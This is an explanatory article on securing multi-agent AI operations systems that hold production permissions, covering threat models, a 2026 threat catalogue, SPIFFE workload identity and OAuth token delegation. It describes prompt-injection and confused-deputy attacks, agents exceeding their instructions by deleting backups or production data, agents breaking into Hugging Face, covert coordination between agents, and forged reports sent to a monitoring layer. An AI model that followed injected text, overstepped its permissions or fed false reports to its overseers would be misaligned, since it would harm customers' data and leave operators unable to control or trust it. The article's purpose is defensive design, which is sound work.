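# Securing multi-agent AI systems that hold elevated permissions in production

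## What are multi-agent systems with elevated permissions, and how can they fail?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database, editing a file or restarting a server, and carries them out through tools. Several agents that pass tasks, messages or results to one another form a multi-agent system. Some of these systems hold elevated permissions, which means they can change or expose production systems, the live machines and data that a company's customers depend on. An agent needs such permissions to restart services, edit configuration or read customer records, but not to draft text.

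On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), guidance written by six agencies from five countries. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*, each agent in a multi-agent system has its own language model, input stream, tools, permissions, data sources, memory and output stream. A system of five agents therefore has five sets of permissions to get right and five memories that somebody could tamper with. The agencies strongly recommend restricting these systems' access to sensitive data and critical systems, as ASIS International's *Agentic AI safety guidance* notes. They also ask organisations to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task before giving it to an agent. Restricting access is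 hard in cloud operations, where agents need access to critical systems to repair them.

### From alert to repair

A running online service emits telemetry in the form of logs, metrics, and traces. A trace records the path of a request through the services that handled it. Alerting rules based on this telemetry notify an on-call engineer when, for example, response times pass a limit. The engineer works out what broke, what changed recently, and whether to undo the change.

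*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, describes an agent responding to a service that slows down just after a routine deployment. The agent retrieves the recent changes, identifies the service's owner, and runs a few queries to distinguish between possible explanations. It then proposes a remedy, such as switching off a new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. Any step that writes to production must pass policy checks and apply to a small part of the system first, with triggers that undo it if things get worse.

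The survey describes such an agent's authority as a level on a scale, $A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}}, T_k^{\text{write}}, G_k)$, consisting of the agent's read tools, its write tools, and the gates it cannot bypass. Proposing and executing are separate powers, so an agent may be able to draft a configuration change but not apply it.

Suppose a company sells hosted invoicing software to two tenants, tenant A and tenant B. Tenants are customers who share the same infrastructure, so here both tenants' requests run through the same services and reach the same database cluster. A small team of operations agents looks after the system, and an on-call engineer can overrule any of them.

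The triage agent receives alerts, groups those that seem to share a cause, and opens an incident. The diagnosis agent can read logs, metrics, traces, source code and the deployment history, but it cannot change anything. It writes a short report on the incident with a suspected cause and a suggested repair. The remediation agent reads that report and acts on it. It is the only agent with write access to production, where it can restart services, roll back deployments and edit configuration. A monitoring agent reads the telemetry along with the other agents' messages and tool calls, and it can pause the remediation agent or wake the engineer. A second-level monitor checks whether the monitoring agent is working correctly.

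Data and commands take different routes through this system. When a user at tenant A submits a form, a service writes part of it into a log, and the log goes to a telemetry store, where the diagnosis and monitoring agents read it. Commands start with the triage agent, which sends an incident to the diagnosis agent. The diagnosis agent then sends a report to the remediation agent, which sends commands through a policy check to the deployment tools. Through separate command paths, the monitoring agent can pause the remediation agent, and the engineer can control every part of the system. Together, the routes form a loop in which a single report separates text typed by a customer from the agent that can change production.

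Current agents seem much better at the reading half of this job than the repairing half. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of live test applications of 11, 20 and 41 services and injected about sixty overlapping faults within an hour. Every two minutes, the agent woke, saw the alert history and could use 19 tools, some for reading and others for restarting, rolling back or patching code. A policy layer checked the target of each change and recorded forbidden attempts. For each fault, the agent earned a third of the credit for grouping the alerts correctly, another third for also naming the faulty service and file or setting, and the rest for then repairing the fault. One attempted forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets, halved the score for the whole run.

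The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and the agents almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active. The test was harsh, with about six faults running at once, each for only four to twelve minutes, and the result reflects the models tested (including Kimi K2.5) as much as agents in general. On SREGym, an older benchmark that presents one fault at a time, agents had reached 78.5% success at mitigation, and a manager who reads only that number may well grant them write access. Bilal and colleagues find a similar decline in the evidence for safety, which is comparatively strong for assistants that read and diagnose but much less complete for the agents whose permissions can do the most damage, those that change configuration or run without a person in the loop.

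### The basic security terms

Authentication verifies who is calling. When the remediation agent receives a repair request, authentication confirms that the diagnosis agent sent it and not some other program on the network. Authorisation determines what an authenticated caller may do. For example, the diagnosis agent may read tenant A's error logs but may not restart the services that tenant A uses. Least privilege means giving each program only the access its task requires, so the triage agent, which sorts alerts, gets no database password.

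Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a user at tenant B could register a company name that reads like an order to delete a database index, and an error log could pass that name to the diagnosis agent. A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its authority. For example, the diagnosis agent cannot roll back a deployment, but it can write a report so alarming that the remediation agent rolls it back.

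Defence in depth means several independent controls, arranged so that one failure does not expose the whole system. If the hostile company name misleads the diagnosis agent, the policy check in front of the deployment tools should still block the deletion of the index. Independence is the most important part of this definition. If two checks send the same question to the same language model, they are likely to fail on the same input, so the second adds little protection.

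Microsoft's *Security* (2025), a chapter in a guide to multi-agent systems for enterprises, lists a typical set of controls. They include an identity provider for agents; role-based access control (RBAC), which grants permissions to roles and assigns the roles to users or agents; and mutual TLS (mTLS), an encrypted connection in which each side proves its identity with a certificate. A server also validates access policy before each tool call, a log records the time, the caller and hashes of input and output, and a manual override can pause a whole class of agents. The chapter does not match each control to the danger it addresses, which matters because a control that stops one kind of harm can be useless against another.

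### Four sources of harm

An outsider can attack the agents by writing text that they read, without needing a password or a flaw in the code. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes the EchoLeak case, in which one crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data out of an organisation without the recipient clicking on anything. Identity checks do little against such text, because the agent that obeys it is genuine and has valid credentials. The invoicing company has to rely on the layers that limit what a deceived agent can reach: narrow permissions, separation of the two tenants' data, and control over egress (traffic leaving the protected environment). Monitoring should catch some of what those layers miss.

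An attacker who takes over one agent can use it to exploit the others. Suppose the attacker compromises the triage agent through injected text or a poisoned software package. The triage agent has few permissions, so the attacker uses it to send requests to agents that have more. Language models appear to be easy targets for this. In a study that Nguyen and colleagues cite, attacks that exploited trust between agents succeeded at a rate of 82.4%, compared with 41.2% for direct prompt injection. A model that refused a command from a person might still execute it when another agent asked. Shared credentials then make the compromised agent hard to identify. If twenty agents log in to a database with one password, the database log shows only the shared account, not which agent asked for the salary table.

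Three layers should protect agents from a compromised peer: verifiable identity for each agent, a record of whose authority each request carries, and rules on which service may connect to which. Operators often enforce the connection rules with a service mesh, a set of proxies that carries traffic between services. Encryption alone gives little protection because a compromised agent communicates with its peers over its own valid connection.

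An agent can exceed its instructions even when no attacker is involved. For example, the remediation agent might delete tenant B's backups when asked to reduce the storage bill. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, gives almost the same example in its list of agent risks, alongside incidents in which agents deleted production data because of a hallucination. OpenAI's agents also had no outside attacker directing them when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Authentication does not stop such an agent, so the system has to rely on role-based permissions, checks before each tool call, human approval and monitoring.

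Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues describe an approval screen that reads "Update customer record" while the tool behind it edits a production database directly. A workflow with five agents can turn one decision into five approval requests, and reviewers who face too many requests begin to approve them without reading. Some systems also approve a request automatically if nobody responds in time, so an attacker who files one on a Friday with a two-hour timeout gets it executed before anyone looks on Monday.

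Finally, an attacker can compromise the infrastructure the agents run on, including the machines, container platform, certificate authority and shared configuration files. One entry in the 2026 catalogue describes a shared policy file that requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500. An attacker who raises that threshold to $50,000 changes every agent's behaviour at once. A monitor that flags agents behaving differently from the rest would miss the change because it affects them all. In the invoicing company, the same attacker could rewrite the policy check on the deployment tools.

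This problem should be handled in the layers below the agents, because better instructions to the agents cannot fix it. Those layers should provide workload identity (a cryptographic identity issued to a running program rather than a person), short-lived credentials, encrypted connections, and isolation between machines. The second-level monitor also helps if it runs on separate infrastructure from everything it checks.

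One of these dangers can lead to another in a single incident. Hostile text in a log may compromise the diagnosis agent, which may then cause the remediation agent to change the shared configuration.

### Why ordinary service security falls short

The invoicing company's export service makes the same three calls, written by a programmer, every time it runs, so an engineer can permit those calls and block everything else. The diagnosis agent composes new queries for each incident, so engineers can list its tools but not the order in which it will use them or the arguments it will supply.

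Nguyen and colleagues trace the difficulty to four assumptions in most existing security frameworks: deterministic control flow, bounded trust boundaries, stateless execution, and identifiable adversarial inputs. None of these holds in the example. The same alert may lead to different repairs on two nights. The diagnosis agent's report carries customers' text across a trust boundary that nobody defined. An agent's memory of last week's incident affects its decision today. A malicious log line can look like an ordinary one.

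The last of these arises because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, whereas a well-built database interface keeps a command separate from the values inside it. Conventional validation does not restore the separation. A validator can confirm that the "error message" field contains a string, but that string may still contain an instruction. In what Nguyen and colleagues call "policy-level remote code execution", the attacker steers the model's choice of action and the tools then work as their programmers intended, so there is no code flaw to patch. An attack can even change which tools the agent uses while leaving its final answer harmless, so a filter that inspects only answers would miss it.

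Passing work between agents makes this worse. Once the diagnosis agent has summarised a poisoned log line, the remediation agent sees a finding from a fellow agent but not the query that produced it. The company could make the remediation agent repeat every query before it acts, but customers would wait longer for the repair. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes this trade-off between security, performance and coordination in its definition of the field.

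Ordinary controls still matter a great deal. If the remediation agent has no permission to read tenant A's invoices, text in a log can't give it that permission. But an engineer setting an agent's permissions has to assume that it may at some point attempt anything its tools allow, whereas expected behaviour was a good enough guide for the export service.

### The 2026 threat catalogue and its scores

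Nguyen and colleagues wrote their catalogue in response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards institute. They started with an 86-chapter technical description of production multi-agent systems and prompted a generative AI model to reason like an attacker about each component. The model also had to explain why each threat differs from those facing a single stateless model. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. The taxonomy they used for scoring has 193 main items in nine categories, and many of these items cover several narrower threats.

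The team scored sixteen security and governance frameworks on every item. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. A framework counts as covering an item if it scores at least 2. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative (ASI) covered the most items, at 65.3%. The Generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and ATFAA-SHIELD, a framework by two authors at Amazon Web Services, tied at 62.2%. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attack techniques against AI systems, covered 52.8%, and a framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covered 50.8%. The lowest coverage was 6.2%.

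| Threat category | Items | Highest-scoring framework | Its mean score (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP ASI | 2.00 |
| Data leakage | 34 | CDAO | 1.71 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP ASI, CDAO, MITRE ATLAS | 2.14 |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP ASI | 2.16 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP ASI | 2.12 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | CDAO | 1.68 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.09 |
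| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA | 1.83 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.06 |

Coverage is a generous measure because it counts indirect guidance. OWASP's framework offers a direct and specific mitigation for only 28 of the 193 items, about one in seven. Averaged over all sixteen frameworks, the weakest categories are non-determinism (1.231) and data leakage (1.340). At the invoicing company, a repair that worked in Monday's test may have a different result on Tuesday, and tenant A's records may appear in a report about tenant B.

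The ranking is less reliable than its decimal places suggest. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many people scored the items or how often two scorers agreed. Whether an item counts as covered depends on whether it scores 1 or 2, and first place leads the tie for second by six items. Nguyen and colleagues also claim in the abstract that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category, but their results contradict this. OWASP's framework covers 65.3% overall, which would be impossible if it covered half or less of every category. The results do support the weaker claim that no category's average score across the sixteen frameworks reaches 1.6, the level the team treats as a sign that most frameworks cover a category meaningfully.

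Every item also counts equally. Injection, the main way in for outsiders, accounts for 7 of the 193 items, so a framework that dealt with it perfectly would gain less than four percentage points. Five items score 1 in every framework, including "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a catch-all that no framework could be expected to address. Three more concern two particular planning algorithms, which an operations agent may never use. Some of the low totals reflect purpose more than quality, because several of the sixteen documents set out governance or ethical principles and did not aim to prescribe technical controls.

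The catalogue is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking, and even as a checklist it needs to be used with care. It describes its items as plausible attack vectors, not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities or observed attacks. Several entries attach exact percentages to scenarios that read like illustrations, and these should not be quoted as measurements. The catalogue also doesn't estimate how often each threat occurs, which is what a company with a limited security budget would most like to know.

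A high score doesn't rule out gaps that matter to a team of agents. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) lists threats missing from another OWASP document, which was written specifically for multi-agent systems. One is covert coordination that emerges between agents without any injected instruction. Another is confusion in an agent that has to interpret messages from several agents with different roles, as the invoicing company's monitoring agent does all night.

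## How does an agent prove which agent it is?

When the remediation agent asks the deployment tools to roll back a release, the tools need to verify that the request comes from that agent. The traditional proof is a stored secret, such as a password or an API key, which the agent sends with each request. But somebody has to deliver that secret to the agent and store it securely, and access to that storage requires another credential.

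Workload identity avoids this regress. The platform that starts a program already has a record of which machine it runs on and which container it belongs to, so an issuing authority can check those facts and give the program a short-lived cryptographic identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for these identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists SPIFFE and SPIRE together as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

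### How SPIRE issues an identity

A SPIFFE identity is a string of text. The remediation agent's might be:

`spiffe://prod.invoicing.example/ops/remediation-agent`

The first part, `prod.invoicing.example`, names the trust domain, which is the set of workloads whose identities one authority issues. The company chooses the rest of the string. Anyone can copy the string, so an agent proves its identity with a signed document that contains it. The document is either an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use, or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short piece of text.

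An engineer first registers the agent with the SPIRE server, the authority for the trust domain. The registration entry lists the agent's identity string, the machines it may run on, and the conditions its process must meet. On Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, one condition might be that the process runs under the service account `remediation`.

The next step is node attestation, in which a machine proves its identity. A small SPIRE program on the machine sends evidence to the server. (SPIRE's documentation calls this program an agent, although it contains no language model.) On a rented cloud machine, the evidence can be a signed statement from the cloud provider giving the machine's account and instance number. On the company's own hardware, it can come from a security chip. The server verifies the evidence, gives the program an identity, and sends it only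 that machine's registration entries.

The next step, workload attestation, happens when the remediation agent starts. The agent requests an identity from the node program through a local socket, a channel that other machines can't reach, and sends no password. The node program uses the operating system's kernel to identify the process at the other end of the socket. It then queries Kubernetes for the process's container and service account, and compares the results with the registration entry.

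If they match, the node program creates a key pair and requests a signed certificate for the public key from the server. It passes the certificate and private key to the agent on the same machine, so the private key never leaves that machine. The agent presents the certificate to the deployment tools and proves in the mTLS handshake that it holds the private key. The tools check the certificate against the trust bundle, which contains the trust domain's public verification keys, and then look up what that identity may do. About halfway through the certificate's lifetime, the node program obtains a new one with a new key, and the agent keeps running without a restart.

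The server relies on the cloud provider to identify the machine, and the node program relies on the kernel to identify the process. An intruder with administrator rights on a machine controls its kernel and can obtain the identity of every workload registered there. The intruder can't obtain identities registered only for other machines, which is a good reason to run the remediation agent and the triage agent on different machines.

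### How long a stolen credential works

Suppose an attacker copies the remediation agent's certificate and private key. If the certificate has lifetime $L$ and age $a$ when stolen, the copy works for another $L - a$. When SPIRE replaces certificates at half their lifetime, $a$ is between 0 and $L/2$, so if the theft is equally likely at any moment, the copy works for $3L/4$ on average.

| Lifetime | Shortest use after theft | Average | Longest |
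|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 11.25 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90 days | 45 days | 67.5 days | 90 days |

At one command per second, an attacker could send at most 900 commands with a stolen 15-minute certificate, compared with about 7.8 million with a 90-day one. Fifteen minutes is still dangerous, because a single command can delete a database. The larger benefit of the short lifetime is that old copies stop working. A 15-minute certificate found in last month's backup has expired, even if nobody noticed that it had leaked. An engineer can revoke a 90-day certificate early, but only after discovering the theft, and only services that check for revocation will then refuse it.

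A short certificate lifetime doesn't help while the attacker still controls the agent's process, because that process receives each new certificate. The attacker may also exchange a credential for one that lasts longer. An attacker who exchanges a 15-minute identity token for a one-hour cloud session just before the token expires has access for up to 75 minutes. An open connection can also outlast the certificate, since many servers check the certificate only when the connection begins.

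Short lifetimes also make the company depend more heavily on its SPIRE server. If 15-minute certificates are replaced halfway through their lifetime, workloads start losing valid identities about seven and a half minutes after the server fails. The remediation agent could then lose its access during an outage it is meant to repair. SPIRE's default lifetime of one hour leaves at least half an hour to restore the server, and running several servers reduces the risk further.

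### Accepting identities from another authority

The invoicing company might put its second-level monitor in a separate trust domain, `oversight.invoicing.example`, with its own SPIRE server. An intruder who took over the production domain's SPIRE server then couldn't issue an identity for that monitor. But the monitoring agent in production still has to send reports to the second-level monitor, so the oversight domain must accept identities issued by the production domain, which is called federated identity.

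Each server publishes its trust bundle at a web address. An engineer on each side enters the other server's address and specifies how to authenticate it. The servers then fetch each other's bundles regularly, so that new keys arrive before the old ones are retired, and pass the bundles to the workloads that need them. The bundles contain only public keys, so neither side gives the other a secret.

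When the monitoring agent connects, the second-level monitor reads the trust domain in the identity string and checks the certificate against that domain's bundle. A production key can't validate an identity in the oversight domain. A valid certificate doesn't grant access by itself, because the second-level monitor also needs a rule listing the production identities it accepts.

Each side has to trust the other to attest its workloads properly, protect its signing key and publish the right bundle. If the production issuer is compromised, the attacker can create any identity in `prod.invoicing.example`, including the monitoring agent's, and send the second-level monitor reassuring reports. Short certificate lifetimes don't help, because the attacker can sign a new certificate whenever one expires. The damage in the oversight domain depends on what its rules allow. Letting the monitoring agent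 submit reports exposes much less than letting every production workload change settings. The oversight domain can stop the attacker by discarding the production bundle, but doing so also cuts off the genuine monitoring agent until production has new keys.

A similar exchange replaces permanent cloud keys, which a company would have to store and could lose. Suppose the remediation agent runs in the company's own data centre and needs to restore a backup held by a cloud provider. An engineer registers the company's issuer with the provider and writes a rule that lets the agent's identity take on one role. The agent obtains a JWT from SPIRE that names the provider as its audience, and sends it to the provider's token service. The service fetches the issuer's public keys from a web address, checks the token's signature, issuer, audience, subject and expiry, and returns temporary credentials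 for the role.

The subject (here, the identity string) is the part of the rule engineers most need to get right. A rule that checks only the issuer lets any workload with a token from that issuer take on the role. If the issuer is a hosted build service with thousands of customers, those workloads may include strangers' programs.

The provider also trusts whatever keys it finds at the issuer's web address. An attacker can sign tokens in the remediation agent's name by taking over that address and publishing new keys, or by stealing the existing signing key. Forged identity tokens were part of the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026. The company, in turn, relies on the provider to apply the rule correctly, and a compromised token service could grant the role without a valid token.

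### What the certificate leaves out

The remediation agent's SPIFFE identity might stay the same even if an engineer rewrote its instructions or a provider replaced the language model behind it. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish four kinds of identity that people often conflate when discussing agents.

| Kind of identity | What it covers | In the remediation agent's case |
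|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained weights and architecture | The language model that chooses its commands |
| Agent | System prompt, persona and tools | Its repair instructions and its restart, rollback and editing tools |
| Workload | A running process or container | The process that holds the SPIFFE certificate |
| Delegated | Authority from a person or organisation | Permission to act for the on-call engineer |

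Workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content", so an agent deceived by text in a log still passes every identity check. Even a credential that covered the exact model and prompt would not predict the agent's next command, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

A richer identity could still show whether the running agent is the version that the company tested. SPIRE can already do some of this, because a registration entry can require a particular digest, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the agent's container image. If the prompt and tool list are inside the image, editing either one changes the digest, and the new version gets no identity until an engineer approves it. But if the agent loads its prompt from a configuration store, the digest stays the same when the prompt changes. The digest also doesn't cover a model that another company hosts.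 And the deployment tools receive only the resulting name, so they have to rely on the SPIRE server to have applied the right conditions.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card that covers an agent's developer, code package, operator and deployment context. Each has its own signature, and another signature covers all four together. An attacker who compromises the operator's deployment can't substitute a different code package, because the operator's key can't produce the signature the package needs. If the invoicing company bought its diagnosis agent from a vendor, the deployment tools could verify separately that the vendor built the agent and that the invoicing company deployed it. With a SPIFFE certificate, they would have to trust one issuer for both facts.

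The evidence for InterSAGE is thin so far. Zou and colleagues describe their work as a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs, performance measurements and deployment experience to later publications. They say that SPIFFE only binds a key to a workload instance. That is a fair description of the certificate, but it understates what SPIRE can check before issuing one. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction in a log would also keep all four signatures, because none of them covers what the agent has just read.

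*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala et al., 2025) proposes that an agent's identity include its capabilities, provenance, behavioural scope and security posture. The identity would combine decentralised identifiers, which an agent can prove it controls without relying on a central issuer, with verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the agent. Each run of a short-lived agent and each copy of an agent would get its own identity, and a sub-agent's identity would link to its parent.

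Huang and colleagues argue that adapting existing protocols is not enough, partly because agents from different organisations may need to authenticate each other without any authority that both already trust. This matters for agents that deal with unknown agents on the open internet, but much less for the invoicing company, which runs all its own agents and can run its own issuer. Huang and colleagues also argue that issuing and revoking tokens for thousands of agents that each run for a few minutes would overwhelm existing systems. A credential containing more facts seems unlikely to make this easier, because more of them can go out of date.

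Facts about an agent's abilities go out of date especially fast. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital-identity organisation, warned of "identity drift", in which an agent gains capabilities while its trust and authorisation levels stay the same. An identity that listed capabilities might expose the drift, but somebody would have to reissue it after every change. As a simpler alternative, the identity company Spruce Systems (2026) suggested to NIST that the identity and capabilities be assigned to the environment in which the agent runs, much as a container receives storage and network access.

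The case for keeping existing standards is mostly practical. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, companies can already use SPIFFE with OAuth 2.0, a standard for access tokens, to issue narrowly scoped credentials that work only for a particular recipient. *Back to the Future* also says that these standards will have to evolve, and cites newer work that builds on them, such as Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE).

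Otsuka and colleagues conclude, more radically, that identity for agents needs to be designed from first principles. But in their review of ten standards and guidance documents, they rate only the joint entry for WIMSE and SPIFFE as ready for production, and they note that it provides identity but no authorisation. The sensible course for the invoicing company is therefore to use SPIFFE now and log the model version, prompt version and incident number with each action. Those records won't stop a bad command, but they will help an engineer find which version of the agent issued it. Separate signatures for an agent's developer and its code are easier to justify when the company buys the agent from someone else.

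### Shared accounts, old keys and weak account links

Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. These figures come from an industry source and depend on who answered, but they suggest that many companies have yet to take the basic step of giving each agent its own identity.

SPIRE will issue the triage and remediation agents the same identity if they run under the same Kubernetes service account and the registration entry checks nothing else. If a framework runs all the agents inside one process, the kernel can't tell them apart. A compromised triage agent could then present the remediation agent's certificate. The company therefore needs a separate process, service account and registration entry for each agent.

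Engineers can undo this separation by letting agents with different SPIFFE identities exchange them for the same cloud role or database login. Each agent then has every permission attached to that role or login. Sharing also makes it harder to respond to an attack, because disabling the shared account to stop one agent also stops the others.

Some agents use a person's account. NIST's August post describes people giving agents their passwords, and developers running agents locally under their user accounts. Such an agent can impersonate its user and use all of that user's access. If the on-call engineer at the invoicing company let an agent use their account, the agent's commands would appear in the logs as the engineer's.

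People still use long-lived keys because they are often the quickest way to get an agent working. NIST points out that a static API key doesn't prove who is calling, since anyone with a copy can use it, and that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. This is a particular problem for operations agents, because their job is to read those files. If a service writes a database administrator's key into an error log, the diagnosis agent can read it. The agent's read-only role then offers little protection, since the database will accept the key from anyone.

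A JWT is usually a bearer token, so anyone who has a copy can use it until it expires. NIST recommends protocols such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) to protect against token theft. With DPoP, the sender signs a proof for each request with a private key, so a token copied from a log is useless without that key.

An agent's credentials can also remain after an organisation retires it. Kantara's list of risks includes identities left behind in this way and dormant credentials that an attacker can exploit. Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, as a possible way to create, update and revoke agents' identities. If the invoicing company replaces its triage agent, it should delete the old registration entry and any cloud roles or database logins that only the old agent used.

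A flaw in ServiceNow's software shows how an attacker can bypass strong authentication where one system links its users to another's. Companies use ServiceNow to manage IT requests and staff accounts, and its Virtual Agent API lets outside chat tools send messages to its assistant. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, which AppOmni and ServiceNow disclosed in January 2026. The API accepted a static secret that was the same for every customer, then matched the sender to a ServiceNow account by email address alone.

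An attacker who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator without a password. The attack bypassed multi-factor authentication and single sign-on. Costello showed that the attacker could then direct an AI agent to create a new account with administrator rights. ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It updated most of its hosted systems on 30 October 2025 and later said, when the flaw was disclosed, that it knew of no attacks using it.

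A workload certificate could have replaced the shared secret and established which chat tool was calling. But if ServiceNow had still accepted an email address as proof of the user, any compromised chat tool could have impersonated any employee. Secure account linking requires the user to log in to both accounts, or prove control of them in some other way, before the systems treat the accounts as belonging to the same person.

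### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) took comments on its concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. In the paper, Booth and colleagues asked which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether it should be fixed or change with each task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They proposed focusing on agents inside enterprises, including those that deploy software or respond to security problems, and leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

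In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, he told an industry conference that respondents disagreed about whether to evolve existing standards or replace them, and that more favoured evolving them. That preference doesn't settle which approach is technically better, especially when companies that sell identity products have an interest in the answer.

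Submissions to a separate NIST request on agent security support a similar conclusion. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. It lists Okta and Cloudflare among those that want agents to have unique credentials, limited authority and revocation at machine speed.

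NIST has published several documents since the comment period closed. The August blog post warned about shared credentials and long-lived keys, and referred readers to a draft on protecting tokens. On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments on its concept paper. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now invites feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

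*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles cover consumer agents as well as enterprise ones, a wider scope than that of the February paper.

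NIST acknowledges that standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. It plans to demonstrate the principles with commercially available products and then publish a practice guide with example designs, build details and lessons from its laboratory.

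## How is a person's authority passed from one agent to the next?

When the diagnosis agent queries the database, its SPIFFE certificate identifies the agent but not who requested the query. The on-call engineer may have asked for help with an incident, or the agent may be acting on a line it found in a log. The database needs the engineer's name as well as the agent's to decide whether to answer and to leave a useful record.

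A company can pass the engineer's authority to an agent by impersonation or by delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes the two by whether the receiving service can tell the agent from the engineer. Under impersonation it cannot, within whatever rights the impersonation covers. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and its credential names both the agent and the engineer.

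The issuer can limit impersonation to certain actions or a few minutes. But impersonation has the same drawback as lending the agent an account, because the log attributes the agent's commands to the engineer. The database also can't block the agent without blocking the engineer, who may be trying to repair the damage.

### Access tokens and token exchange

Both arrangements commonly use OAuth access tokens. An authorisation server issues the token, and the holder presents it to a service to show what it may do there. If the token is a JWT, the service can read the following fields:

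- `sub`, the subject, is the person whose authority the agent is using.
- `act`, the actor, is the agent using that authority.
- `aud`, the audience, is the service that should accept the token.
- `scope` is the list of actions that the token permits.
- `exp` is the time at which the token expires.

When an agent needs to call another service, it exchanges the token it received for a new one. It sends the authorisation server the received token, which identifies the engineer, and a token that proves the agent's own identity, such as its JWT from SPIRE. It also specifies the service it needs to call and the scope it is requesting. The server validates both tokens, applies the company's policy and issues a token for that service.

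Jones and colleagues make the agent's own token optional, but without it the agent can only impersonate the person. They also warn against letting callers exchange tokens without authenticating, because a thief could then exchange one stolen token for several others.

An agent should request a token for one service at a time. A request for several services and scopes covers every combination, so a token for `read` and `restart` at both the export service and the billing service grants four permissions, even if the agent needs only two.

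### One request, three tokens

At 02:00, tenant A's exports slow down, and the engineer asks the triage agent for help. The triage agent calls the diagnosis agent, which calls a database tool to find which queries are waiting for locks. Each call carries a different token.

| Field | Engineer to triage agent | Triage agent to diagnosis agent | Diagnosis agent to database tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | engineer-7 | engineer-7 | engineer-7 |
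| Actor | none | triage-agent | diagnosis-agent, and before it triage-agent |
| Audience | triage-agent | diagnosis-agent | database-tool |
| Scope | `incident.write`, `logs.read`, `db.stats.read` | `logs.read`, `db.stats.read` | `db.stats.read` |
| Expiry | 02:30 | 02:10 | 02:05 |

The triage agent keeps the power to open an incident and passes on only the two reading permissions. The diagnosis agent reads the logs itself, so the database tool receives a token that permits nothing except reading database statistics. The main fields of that last token look like this:

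```json
{
  "sub": "engineer-7",
  "act": {
    "sub": "diagnosis-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "triage-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "database-tool",
  "scope": "db.stats.read",
  "exp": "02:05"
}
```

A real token also names its issuer and gives the expiry in seconds since 1970. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the previous one. The database tool can use these to log that the diagnosis agent read the statistics on behalf of engineer-7 after a request from the triage agent.

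If $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the three scopes, the company wants $S_3 \subseteq S_2 \subseteq S_1$, so that no agent gains a permission the engineer did not pass on. The standard allows a narrower scope at each exchange, but it does not require one, and it does not require the new token to expire before the old one. The company has to write both rules into its authorisation server's policy.

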